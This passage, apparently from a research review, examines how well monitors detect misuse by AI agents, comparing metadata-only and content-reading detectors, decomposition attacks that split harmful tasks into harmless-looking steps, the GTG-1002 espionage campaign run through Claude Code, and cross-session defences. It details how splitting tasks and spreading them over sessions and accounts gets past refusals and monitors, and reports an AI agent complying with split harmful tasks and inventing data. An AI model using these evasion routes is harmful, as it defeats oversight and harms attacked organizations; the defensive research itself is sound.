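true alarms = 100 × 0.927 ≈ 93

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.071 ≈ 7,093.

By Bayes' rule, only 1.3% of the alarms are true. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 600 hours to find the 93 attacks. The result depends heavily on the assumed share of attacks:

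| Share of sessions attacked | True alarms per 100,000 sessions | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93 | 7,093 | 1.3% |
| 1% | 927 | 7,029 | 12% |
| 86%, as in the RAS-Eval data | 79,960 | 976 | 99% |

If one session in 1,000 is an attack, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alarms to be true. RAS-Eval is too small to measure a rate that low, because each test portion holds about 120 harmless sessions and a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.8%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.09%, an operator would need to run the detector on more than 3,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm.

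As a rough comparison, if a metadata classifier's scores for harmless and attacked sessions follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.640 corresponds to a recall of about 17% at the same 7.1% false-positive rate. The reviewer would get the same 7,093 false alarms but find only about 17 of the 100 attacks.

### Detectors without tool names

Other benchmarks give a more favourable picture of metadata. Abbasi and colleagues tested one detector that comes close to a category-only monitor. It received ten facts about a session and no tool names. These facts included the number of calls, the variety of tools, the share of calls that seemed to write something, and the lengths of the results. The table compares it with detectors that had more information, each trained and tested on the same benchmark:

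| What the detector received | AUROC on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Ten facts, no tool names | 0.830 | 0.741 |
| Ten facts and the number of calls to each tool | 0.879 | 0.797 |
| Ten facts and the order of the tools | 0.936 | 0.840 |
| Full text | 0.999 | 0.996 |

All the scores without content are well above 0.640, so Zavrak's figure is not a general upper limit for metadata. Each added level of detail raised the scores, and the order of the tools helped more than their counts.

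Much of the signal in the ten facts came from result lengths. When Abbasi and colleagues removed these lengths and tested on an unfamiliar field of work, the AUROC fell by 0.11 to 0.22. They suspect that the lengths partly reflect how a language model generated the AgentDrift sessions, since even the harmless steps of attacked sessions had short results. A log that records categories but not result lengths would lack this signal.

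They also tested how much tool names help by training a version of the order-based detector to handle missing names. Its AUROC on AgentDrift was 0.943 with all the names and 0.794 with none. With a log that shows only the category of each action, its score would probably fall between these two.

None of the trained detectors worked on a benchmark other than its own. After training on AgentDrift, all of them, including the full-text detector, scored between 0.473 and 0.520 on AgentDojo, which is no better than guessing. A language model instructed to check whether each action served the user's request scored 0.930 on AgentDojo without training on either benchmark, but it needs the request and the tool arguments. An operator of a category-only monitor would probably have to train it on the organization's own traffic, where examples of real attacks are scarce.

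### What studies of OpenTelemetry traces measured

Zavrak's review of earlier work includes two studies that used OpenTelemetry traces. According to the review, one detected up to 98% of problems and the other had a false-positive rate of 66.7%. The original papers do not support treating the first figure as the best result for metadata or the second as the worst.

Such a trace records each agent run, model call and tool call as a span, or timed step (*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, 2026). Content is optional, so we can't tell from the format alone what a detector could read.

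The 66.7% figure comes from Del Rosario's *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026). Del Rosario trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, although Zavrak's table lists the detector as a tree ensemble. The traces included arguments such as email recipients and web addresses, so the work did not test detection from metadata alone.

The false-positive rate is based on 15 harmless traces. The model labelled ten of them "malicious" and five "suspicious". It labelled nine of the 15 attacks "malicious" and six "suspicious". It cleared none of the traces, so a reviewer who followed up both labels would have had to check every trace.

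In one false alarm, an agent queried a database, made a PDF report and emailed it, and the model mistook this for data theft. The invoice task involves much the same steps. Del Rosario thinks the model learned to treat almost any series of actions as a threat because an estimated 90% of its training examples concerned attacks. Telling the model that most business workflows are harmless made no difference.

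*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 98% figure, which is the detector's accuracy, not its recall. The study covered ordinary faults in two systems, one for stock market questions and one for research and writing. On the stock market system, XGBoost found 97% of the faulty runs, and the published figures imply one false alarm among about 270 normal runs.

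These results are excellent for a detector that relied mainly on metadata, such as the number of steps and tools, though it also used the similarity of prompts. But Pathak and colleagues labelled a run as faulty if it called any agent or tool more than once, returned an error, or left the expected path. The number of steps measures nearly the same thing as the first rule, under which a run would be faulty if the agent read two files with the same tool.

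One of their detectors needed no labelled faults, contrary to Zavrak's summary. It learned only from normal runs, as the system-call detectors did, and was 96% accurate on the stock market system.

The faults that the detectors missed are more relevant to decomposition attacks. Some runs left the expected path but stayed short, without repeated calls or errors, and their measurements closely resembled those of normal runs. Both XGBoost and the detector trained on normal runs missed them. A decomposition attack that follows a short, ordinary path would be hard to detect for the same reason.

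### From tampering to split tasks

All the attacked RAS-Eval sessions came from GLM-4-Flash, while the harmless ones came from eight models. A content classifier might therefore detect attacks partly by recognizing how GLM-4-Flash writes. Zavrak checked whether metadata could identify this model among the harmless sessions and found that it could not (AUROC 0.41). Zavrak did not run this check for content, and the data contain too few harmless GLM-4-Flash sessions to repeat the experiment with that model alone.

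The labels also mark every attempted attack, whether or not it did harm. Zavrak counted every tampered session as attacked, but by Fu and colleagues' definition the attacks succeeded in only 73% of cases, averaged over seven kinds of work. Some correct alarms would therefore send a reviewer to a session where the attack failed.

The advantage of seeing content may not extend to decomposition attacks. Tampering puts false text into a call, where it can look out of place, but in a decomposition attack all the inputs and outputs can be genuine and every call can look ordinary. Zavrak used tree ensembles to judge a session from the average and highest values of the numbers describing its calls. These summary values can reveal an unusual call but are poorly suited to recognizing a harmful combination of normal ones.

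The weak result for metadata is more likely to carry over to decomposition attacks, because the choice and order of tools can also look like everyday work when a task is split.

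## Harmful tasks split into harmless-looking steps

Several research groups have measured how often agents comply with decomposition attacks and how often monitors notice. All the monitors in these tests read text, so the results don't show how well a monitor would detect the attacks if it saw only categorized actions.

The idea of splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking steps is older than today's agents. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that weak models completed harmful tasks more often when a stronger model had solved related harmless tasks for them. Pramod and colleagues trace the underlying argument to Glukhov and colleagues (2023), who held that filtering a model's outputs cannot work in general because a user can assemble a forbidden answer from permitted pieces.

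### Whole tasks and split tasks

DecompBench, a test collection by Kothamasu and colleagues, has 253 harmful tasks of eight kinds, such as data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. Seven agents worked on them in a test environment with working databases, code repositories and file storage. Each agent received every task both as a single request and as a series of three to nine smaller ones, six on average. The researchers cleared the conversation between the smaller requests, so the agent could connect them only through the files and other changes it had left behind.

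A split task counted as refused if the agent declined any of its steps. A task counted as completed only if the final result passed every check.

| Agent | Whole: refused | Whole: completed | Split: refused | Split: completed | Split: failed without refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 0% | 6% | 68% | 26% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 0% | 6% | 68% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0% | 9% | 64% | 26% |
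| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 3% | 6% | 53% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 0% | 17% | 48% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 0% | 15% | 43% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 16% | 2% | 32% | 66% |

Six of the seven agents refused nearly all the whole tasks but few of the split ones. The refusal rate per step is even lower. For example, if an agent refuses one of the six steps in 6% of tasks, it refuses about 1% of all steps.

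Refusals fall further when the pieces look more harmless. Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, an older benchmark whose harmful tasks were not designed to be split. GPT-5-mini's refusals there fell only from 46% to 24%.

The researchers checked that the steps in DecompBench looked harmless by showing all 1,522, one at a time, to three guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Each guard model labelled about 97% of the steps harmless, and a person who checked 150 of them mostly agreed. The most sensitive guard model flagged about 53 steps. Even if each of those belonged to a different task, a monitor that judged every step alone would have flagged only about a fifth of the tasks.

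### Why split tasks fail

Agents failed to complete between 32% and 68% of the split tasks, mostly because they made mistakes. Refusals accounted for only 3% to 32% of these failures, depending on the agent. For four of the seven agents, the most common mistake was misusing a service, for example with a malformed command. Other mistakes included failing to find the right table or folder, misreading a value saved in an earlier step, and running out of steps.

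In 57% of 198 failed attempts by GPT-5-mini, the first error came in the last third of the steps. By then the agent had completed most of the steps, and some of them may have been harmful in themselves.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than smaller models from the same families. They refused more often, and they also failed more often without refusing. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute the latter to overthinking. Such failures are weak protection, because the agent may succeed once its developer improves it.

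Some of these mistakes would appear even in a log that omits content. A malformed command produces a failed tool call with an error type, and an agent that runs out of steps leaves an unusually long session. A category-only monitor that also sees whether each call succeeded could notice both. But it would mainly catch attempts that were failing anyway, since a successful attack need not involve many errors. It would also flag harmless agents that struggle, as in Yagubyan's office tasks, where irregular tool use often accompanied wrong answers. DecompBench has no matching harmless tasks, so nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from it.

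### From the first harmful commitment to the final act

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues has 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks, each made up of several requests. The harmful tasks have between three and thirteen requests, with a median of seven. The benchmark builds on DecomposedHarm, a data set by Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues (2025). DecomposedHarm contains only the user's requests, so Pramod and colleagues had a language model, Gemma 4, write the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results.

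Chen and colleagues proposed an inexpensive monitor for decomposition attacks. After each request, it reads all the requests so far, estimates how likely they are to serve a harmful goal, and stops the session if the estimate crosses a threshold. Pramod and colleagues report that a small model with a well-designed prompt did this better than reasoning models, at a fraction of the cost.

In scoring their monitor, Chen and colleagues accepted any flag up to the request that made the harmful goal achievable. A flag on the very first request therefore earned full credit, even though the user might have asked only for a web search. The harm window described earlier penalizes early flags as well as late ones. Its boundaries depend on three points in a session:

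- E, where the agent first commits to any harmful action
- O, where it commits to the final goal
- X, where it carries that goal out.

These always come in the order E ≤ O ≤ X, although they may coincide. The window runs from E to X.

One session in the benchmark has 72 messages, numbered from 0. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at 25, commits to the final goal at 67 and achieves it at 68. A first flag at message 14 is too early, because an unsent draft has harmed nobody. A first flag at 25 or 67 earns credit, and one at 71 is too late. The window for earning credit is 44 messages long in this session. The median window is 10 messages for split tasks and 2 for hijacked agents, which usually obey the planted instruction right after reading it.

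The benchmark includes each harmful task twice, once as it is and once with unrelated harmless requests mixed in, for a total of 1,164 sessions. The labels also show that in 636 of these sessions, the agent did some lesser harm before it committed to the final goal. Those sessions would probably not meet DecompBench's requirement that no step be harmful when read alone.

The language model that assigned the labels found no concretely harmful action in another 105 sessions. Pramod and colleagues left these sessions out when they calculated recall and timing, because a session without such an action has no window. Some of these sessions may come closest to a pure decomposition attack, so the published recall may omit some of the hardest cases.

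### What the earlier steps add

Each monitor was a language model that gave messages a suspicion score from 1 to 10. The table gives results for four monitors that ran on Gemma 4, with thresholds that flagged at most 10% of the harmless sessions:

| What the monitor read | What it judged | AUROC | Recall | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
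| Whole history | The purpose of all the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Whole history | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations selected from the whole history | The suspicion they raise | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

The monitor that read one message at a time missed 22% of the harmful sessions, while the one that read the whole history and judged its purpose missed 4%. The monitor in the third row also had the history but judged the agent's current action, as the single-message monitor did, and it missed 6%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the history.

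Reading the history and judging its purpose also helps small models. It raised the AUROC by 0.033 to 0.089 on nine models. A model with 2 billion parameters reached a recall of 88% this way on the sessions without added requests, compared with 69% from single messages. Asking Qwen3.6 27B for step-by-step reasoning made the monitor's output 38 to 113 times as long and slightly lowered the AUROC.

Llama Guard 4 is one of the guard models that labelled about 97% of DecompBench's steps harmless. When Pramod and colleagues gave the same model the conversation up to each agent message, it flagged 83% of the harmful sessions that had no added requests, within the same 10% limit. The conversation history cannot explain the whole difference, because the model also saw the agent's actions, many of which were harmful in themselves, and the researchers tuned its threshold to their data.

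Information about earlier steps also helps agents resist these attacks. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), attacks spread over several turns succeeded 48% to 66% of the time against unprotected agents and 20% to 34% against agents with the strongest existing defence. A new method reduced these rates further by giving the agent safety evidence from the session so far before it chose its next action.

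None of this helps if the steps are in different records. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) points out that a monitor that scores one transcript at a time cannot connect the steps of a task spread over several accounts.

False alarms are a serious problem even for monitors that read everything. If one session in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor with 95.6% recall and a 10% false-positive rate raises about 105 false alarms for every true one. Pramod and colleagues tried to limit the false-positive rate to 2% by setting stricter thresholds for three main monitors, each on split tasks and on hijacked agents. In five of the six cases, no threshold met the limit, because too many harmless sessions had received the top score.

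### Alarms that come too early

The best monitor in the table raised its first flag inside the harm window in about half of the harmful sessions. That figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold on the same sessions they tested it on. With a threshold set beforehand on separate harmless sessions, the monitor first flagged 38% of harmful sessions inside the window, 52% too early and 2% too late. It never flagged the remaining 8%.

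For a rough comparison with the 38%, an alarm at a random message would fall inside the window perhaps a quarter to a third of the time. Harmful sessions averaged 30 messages, or 42 with the added requests, and the median window was 10 messages long.

However, many early flags were reasonable. Of the 21 that Pramod and colleagues examined, 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or collecting details about a target. Two concerned steps that were already harmful, so the label came too late, and one was a mistake. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the best monitor's share from 50% to 63%, and starting it sixteen messages earlier raised it to 86%.

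The monitor with the highest recall did badly on timing partly because it also scored the user's messages, and often flagged a request just before the agent acted on it. Counting only its scores for the agent's own messages raised its share inside the window from 17% to 41%.

Whether an early flag is a mistake also depends on the response to it. Ending a session over a suspicious draft may interrupt legitimate work, while asking the user a question causes little disruption. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao et al., 2026) trains a monitor on this distinction. Its reward favours letting the agent continue until the first visible sign of risk, then asking for clarification, and then stopping the agent before the harm becomes irreversible.

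Pramod and colleagues also tested whether monitors react to what an agent does or to how a conversation sounds. They took harmful sessions, cut them off where the agent would first have done harm, and added a refusal. At the usual threshold, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions on most models. On Gemma 4, the monitor that judged the purpose of the tasks flagged 95%. These alarms would take up reviewers' time with users whom the agent refused anyway.

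*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency to flag too early, although it concerned accidents. It had 16 language models watch 1,139 sessions in which a careless agent was on course to cause damage, such as deleting important files. The best model both stopped the agent at the right time and named the right risk in 41% of sessions. On average, the models stopped the agent too early in 47% of sessions and too late in 0.4%.

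Sun and colleagues suspected that many models were reacting to words such as "transfer" or "knife", so they replaced such words with neutral ones. After the change, 115 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's early interruptions moved into the right window, compared with at most 27 for each of three open-weight models. The researchers conclude that the open-weight models depend more on alarming vocabulary. These counts alone don't establish that, because they leave out early interruptions that became late or disappeared.

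### Synthetic sessions and fixed attacks

The timing results depend on uncertain labels. A language model labelled the start of each harm window. When a model from another company labelled 40 of the sessions, it marked the same message in 27. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all, which people might also dispute.

Gemma 4 wrote every agent message and tool result in the benchmark. The researchers had told it the harmful goal so that it would understand the requests. This might have made the sessions unnaturally easy to recognize. To check, they had Gemma rewrite 50 sessions without knowing the goal, and a monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before. This suggests that telling Gemma the goal made little difference, but other features of the generated text could still make the sessions easier to recognize. Real tool results would also contain the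 errors and irrelevant detail that a model tends to leave out.

The attackers in these tests did not adapt to the monitor. In a small additional experiment, a language model reworded finished sessions but could not change what the agent had done, and the reworded sessions rarely got past the monitors. In AI control experiments, where the agent is the adversary and plans its own actions, monitors have missed a much larger share of attacks.

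### What a category log would keep

The 95.6% recall was measured on a text monitor, so it is only a reference point for category-only monitors. It isn't a strict upper limit, since a better text monitor might exceed it. But removing detail never helps the best possible monitor, so 95.6% recall from categories alone would be surprising.

The single-message monitor's 78.4% would be the first result lost if the monitor saw only action categories. That result came from judging what the agent was doing in each message, for example whether an email was deceptive, and a category-only monitor can't make that judgement.

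The text monitors gained a lot from history because they could combine the meanings of separate steps. A reader who knows that an agent collected employees' addresses and then drafted a deceptive email can guess what the next email is for. A category-only monitor can process the whole history with very little compute, but it sees only "web search", "file write" and "message sent", which also describe someone preparing a newsletter. The order and frequency of actions could still help if split tasks tend to use unusual combinations, but none of these studies measured that.

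Session length seems to be little help in telling harmful sessions from harmless ones. Without added requests, harmful sessions averaged 30.4 messages and harmless ones 27.6. Harmful sessions with added requests were much longer, but only because the researchers had lengthened them and not the harmless ones.

In a small experiment, Pramod and colleagues hid the user's stated intent in 50 harmful sessions, and the monitor's recall changed only from 70% to 72%. When they also hid the agent's explanations, recall rose to 84%. False alarms may have risen too, because the researchers had set the threshold on harmless sessions with nothing hidden. Still, recall apparently did not depend on the stated intent or the explanations as long as the tool calls remained. This is encouraging for logs that keep commands and other arguments but leave out prompts and replies, which Claude Code can produce with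 its setting for tool details. The experiment did not test category-only logs, which leave out the arguments as well.

Alarms would also be harder to time. The harm window starts with a commitment that is visible only in the content, so a category-only monitor can't detect when it starts. The monitor could instead raise an alarm before every action of a risky type, such as a payment or an outgoing message. Such an alarm would often come before the final act, but most of the actions it interrupted would be ordinary work. On the other hand, alarming words can't trigger false alarms, because the monitor doesn't see them. If the log records refusals as separate events, as Claude Code's does, the monitor could also give less weight to sessions in which the agent declined.

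Nobody has published a comparison with and without content, like Zavrak's, for split tasks. Researchers could produce one by reducing the sessions of Pramod and colleagues to categories, since the benchmark includes harmless sessions and labels for timing. They would first have to merge the tool names, because the name of one of the 25 simulated tools reveals a harmful purpose. They should also ignore the sizes of the tool results, which reflect how Gemma writes rather than how real tools respond.

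## Misuse spread over many sessions and accounts

A monitor that reads the full history of one session still misses steps taken in other sessions. A user can start a new session at any time, and a determined one can open more accounts. Catching a task spread out like this requires connecting the sessions first. Anthropic investigated the best-documented real case of misuse across many accounts, but it has published little about how it first noticed the campaign. The experimental defences against this kind of misuse read text, so their results show what connecting sessions can achieve when the monitor can read the content.

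### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign mentioned earlier. Anthropic calls the group responsible GTG-1002 and believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the group used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most serious steps. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the operators had to check its results.

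The operators presented the work to Claude as separate technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone, and claimed to be testing defences for security firms. Their own software kept track of the whole operation and combined results from many sessions. Logan Graham, who leads the team at Anthropic that studies dangerous capabilities, told a U.S. House hearing in December 2025 that the attackers had also built a network of accounts. Separate instances of the model worked on different parts of the attacks, so a monitor reading any one session would have seen only part of an attack.

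Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, notified the affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping early detection systems for autonomous attacks. It also shared technical evidence with other AI developers and is developing ways to investigate large operations spread over many accounts.

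*Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Cisco's security research group Talos, found the same approach in prompt logs from attackers' computers. The attackers split risky actions over several sessions and files, which was an effective way to get past the models' safeguards.

### What revealed the campaign

Anthropic's report says only that the "sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". Graham added that the company runs several detection systems, including classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, which search for known patterns in files or text. One of the company's systems triggered an immediate human investigation, but neither account names the system or the signal.

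"Sustained" could mean that the volume of activity crossed a limit, which a monitor could detect from metadata. It could also mean that a classifier reading the content had many chances to detect something. The second reading seems more likely because both kinds of system Graham named normally examine content, but he did not say they were the only kinds.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* says Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. This plausibly describes the ten-day investigation, but Anthropic doesn't say in its own accounts that it first discovered the campaign this way.

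The campaign's speed is also easy to mistake for the trigger. At its peak, the model made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic's shorter announcement of the same name first gave the rate as thousands per second, and the company corrected it the next day.) Anthropic cites this pace as evidence that the model worked without a person directing each step. It drew other conclusions about the campaign in a similar way:

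| Observation | What Anthropic took it to support | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Several requests per second at the peak | The model worked largely on its own | Times |
| A large gap between the data going in and the text coming out | The model analyzed stolen data itself instead of explaining it to people | Sizes or token counts |
| Activity that followed the Chinese working day, lunch breaks and national holidays | The group had links to the Chinese state | Times |
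| Targets that matched known Chinese interests | The group had links to the Chinese state | Content |

The first three observations can be made without access to content, and a log with the fields that Claude Code exports by default would have included them. However, Anthropic used them to interpret an operation it already knew was hostile. A company that runs agents on its own data during office hours could produce the same three patterns, so they would be much weaker evidence before anyone had raised an alarm.

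### How much splitting helps an attacker

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) studied attackers who spread harmful questions over many separate queries. To counter these attacks, they proposed stateful defences, which keep a record of a user's earlier queries and replies, judge them together, and block the user if they add up to misuse. To test such defences, they built Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, which consists of two data sets, one on biology and one on cybersecurity.

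The attacker in these tests has a weak model that will answer anything and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. Brown and colleagues measure how much the strong model adds:

misuse uplift = success rate with the strong model − success rate of the weak model alone.

The researchers needed questions that were too hard for weak models and that strong models refused to answer. A strong model can add little uplift on a question the weak model can already answer, and an attacker has no reason to split a question that the strong model will answer directly.

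The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, to be more harmful. Several strong models that would answer such questions agreed on the answers to 4,042 of 4,800 candidates. Safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of those. After removing questions that weak models could answer, the researchers kept 50 on biology, about 1% of the candidates. The agreed answers served as the answer key, so a mistake that all the strong models shared would count as correct.

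The table shows success rates on these 50 questions. The third column is for the researchers' own version of the decomposition attack, and the last is for the best of four other ways to get around refusals.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Question split up | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 51% | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 46% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 66% | 67% |
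| o3 | 31% | 69% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 74% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 82% | 89% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 81% | 86% |

The weak model alone did little better than guessing. Splitting helped most with the models that refused most. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48% of the smaller ones. On ordinary WMDP questions, which strong models answer without refusing, splitting made the results worse. This suggests that the gain came from avoiding refusals rather than from smaller questions being easier to answer. The gain was also smaller on the cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them.

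These tests used question-and-answer models from 2024 and 2025, without tools. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine mostly newer models as agents with five tools, and compared three ways to deliver the same split task. An attempt counted as successful if it produced at least half of the components on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% when the agent received all the parts in one request, 26% over several requests in one session, and 37.4% when each part went to a new session. The share of refusals among the failures also fell. The increase did not occur in every model, and the study covered only two harmful goals, but the results suggest that starting new sessions can add to the effect of splitting.

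### Defences that remember earlier queries

Brown and colleagues first tested a defence without memory, using the guard model Llama Guard 3 to distinguish pieces of the harmful questions from pieces of ordinary WMDP questions. This is difficult because both sets cover similar subjects. The model's AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.71 for prompts from another kind of attack. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89, respectively.

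The researchers then simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier queries each. For every user, the stateful defence stored up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts and had a language model judge them together. This raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with the much larger Llama 3 70B. Memory seems most useful to a model that can work out how the stored prompts fit together. All the defences raised more false alarms at the same recall when harmful prompts made up a smaller share of a user's history.

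Isak and Dressman's defence, Magnet, stores labels instead of prompts. A language model reads what the agent produced in each session and marks which items it contains from a list of components of known attacks. The result for session j is a row of ones and zeros, vⱼ. Magnet combines the rows of all of a user's sessions:

V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ.

The sign ∨ means "or", so a component stays marked in V once any session has produced it. Magnet raises an alarm when V contains enough components of one attack. In tests, its recall was 75.0%, compared with 44.6% for the same language model judging each session alone. Both had a precision of about 95%, though precision depends on the mix of harmful and harmless users in the test.

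Both defences depend on knowing which sessions belong to the same user. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* instead groups sessions from different accounts by the similarity of their text, and a language model reviews suspicious groups. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that the provider has no trustworthy account names or network addresses. They trained their system to recognize requests that could serve the same harmful goal even when the topics look unrelated.

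| Defence | How it links sessions | What it keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Account | Up to 30 suspicious prompts per user | AUROC 0.86 |
| Isak and Dressman | User ID | Labels for what each session produced | Recall 75.0%, precision about 95% |
| *Stateful Online Monitoring* | Similar text | Suspicious text, in groups | Recall 65.8%, false-positive rate 1.47% |
| *TwinGate* | Similar text | Numerical summaries of requests | Recall above 76%, false-positive rate below 0.2% |

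These results can't be ranked against each other, because the attacks, the harmless traffic and the units differ. *TwinGate* counts false positives per request, while *Stateful Online Monitoring* counts them per conversation. The table's figures for *Stateful Online Monitoring* come from a test with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. In that test, a monitor that read each session alone had a recall of 55% at the same false-positive rate. With only ten harmless conversations per harmful one, recall was 81% to 87% at false-positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%, compared with 75% at 2.7% for the single-session monitor. *Stateful Online Monitoring* states that its monitor helps but does not solve the problem. In a stream of 27,200 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean wrongly interrupting about 400 of them.

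Magnet comes closest to a monitor of categorized records, because its last step uses only labels. But its labels describe the product of a session, such as a fake login page, and a model has to read the content to assign them. The same method would fail with the categories in an event log, because after a few days of ordinary work almost every active user of a coding agent would have "file read", "command run" and "file write" marked. A category-only monitor would have to use how often and when the actions occurred, not just whether they did.

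### What metadata could show across sessions

Whether a monitor can link misuse across sessions and accounts depends first on who holds the log. An employer can usually connect an employee's sessions, because Claude Code's exported events go to the employer's log system and often include an email address. In the GTG-1002 case, the attackers were the customers, so an exported log would have gone to them, and only the provider could have compared their accounts.

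Linking sessions restores the order of actions an attacker spread across them, but the full sequence may still look ordinary. Suppose the salary thief from the earlier example reads and summarizes the file on Monday and emails the summary on Thursday. If a monitor links the two sessions by user, the thief gains nothing by splitting the work, but the combined record still looks like the invoice task.

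Totals across sessions are more promising because no single session contains them. A monitor can use linked metadata to calculate how many sessions an account runs at once, how many actions it takes in a week, how long it goes without a break, and how much more data it reads than it writes. An operation against 30 organizations at several requests per second would probably be unusual by some of these measures, but a small theft over two sessions would not.

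High volume has many innocent causes, such as a company using agents to test its software overnight. The monitor therefore needs to compare an account with its own past or with accounts that do similar work. Spreading an operation across many accounts also makes each account's totals less informative. Accounts that start, pause and stop together might belong to one operator, but the accounts of colleagues in the same office might show the same pattern. Brown and colleagues suggest that opening and switching accounts may itself create anomalies, though they did not test this.

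For other questions, the monitor needs content. Metadata cannot show whether two sessions concern the same target, unless a field such as a folder path happens to reveal it. It also cannot show what one session contributed to the next. A file written in one session may or may not be the file read in another. In the tests, the defences benefited from linked sessions by comparing users' requests or the agent's outputs, neither of which a category log records.

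False alarms add up over a user's sessions, just as they do over the actions in one session. If each harmless session has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a user with 100 sessions has a 63% chance of at least one. A monitor that flags a user after any single alarm would eventually flag most of the heaviest users. It could require several alarms instead, but then it would miss more of the attackers who trigger only one or two.

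### The privacy cost of linking sessions

To link sessions, an operator must know which ones belong together and keep the records long enough to compare them. Both requirements conflict with the privacy reasons for keeping a reduced log.

The GTG-1002 case suggests how long a provider needs to keep its logs. Anthropic detected the campaign up to two weeks after the first confirmed offensive activity and investigated for another ten days, so the earliest relevant records could have been about 24 days old by the end. A provider that deleted its logs after a week would have lost the beginning of the campaign, and a slower campaign would require even longer retention. The provider can't know in advance whose records it will need, so it has to keep everyone's.

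Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace all of a user's queries to one stable identity. They acknowledge that attackers may change accounts, but point out that this takes effort, such as setting up new payment methods. They suggest that providers could use stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to obtain, with the rules that require banks to identify their customers as a possible model. Isak and Dressman, who also tested only a single user ID, suggest linking accounts by payment details, device fingerprints, login tokens or network addresses.

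Such checks would affect every user, including people who can't easily prove their identity or have good reasons to stay anonymous. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. When the provider could not link an attacker's identities, none of the ten stopped decomposition attacks while keeping wrongly blocked requests within strict limits.

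*TwinGate* does not rely on user identity, but it has to process the text of every request. A provider that examines more of what its users ask can therefore know less about who they are, and vice versa. A category-only monitor has no text to compare, so it relies heavily on identity to link sessions. If the operator also removes identity from the log, the monitor has little besides timing to link them.

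Linked metadata also reveals more than a list of categories suggests. Anthropic could recognize lunch breaks and national holidays in the attackers' activity. The same kind of records would show when an ordinary employee starts work, takes breaks or observes a religious holiday. An employer that leaves out prompts to protect staff privacy could still have a detailed record of employees' working days.

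An operator could avoid some of this exposure by replacing each email address with a code that stays the same for that person, and letting a reviewer look up the name only after an alarm. Claude Code already does something similar with the names of third-party plugins. A code offers limited protection in a small team, where colleagues may recognize a person just from the hours they are active. The monitor could also keep weekly totals and delete the individual entries, which would preserve signals such as volume but lose the order of actions.

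## Using event records to decide what gets a full review

A monitor of event records can pick out the actions that need a closer look, and a language model can then read the content of only those actions. This costs less than reading everything and leaves more private text unread. Researchers have tested this design on malicious requests, careless work and hijacked agents, but apparently not on decomposition attacks.

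### The gate and the auditor

Zhang and colleagues send every event to a separate log. Agents can add entries but can't read or change them, so a malicious agent can't remove evidence afterwards. The log records in full the agent's actions and their outcomes, its written reasoning, and the data it exchanges with other systems.

Before an action runs, a set of fixed rules, called the gate, determines whether it gets a full review. Some rules check only the pending action, for example its type (command, file edit, message or browser action) or a pattern in its arguments. Others also check earlier event records, so a rule can select an outgoing transfer for review if the agent has already read sensitive data. If no rule applies, the action runs without a full review.

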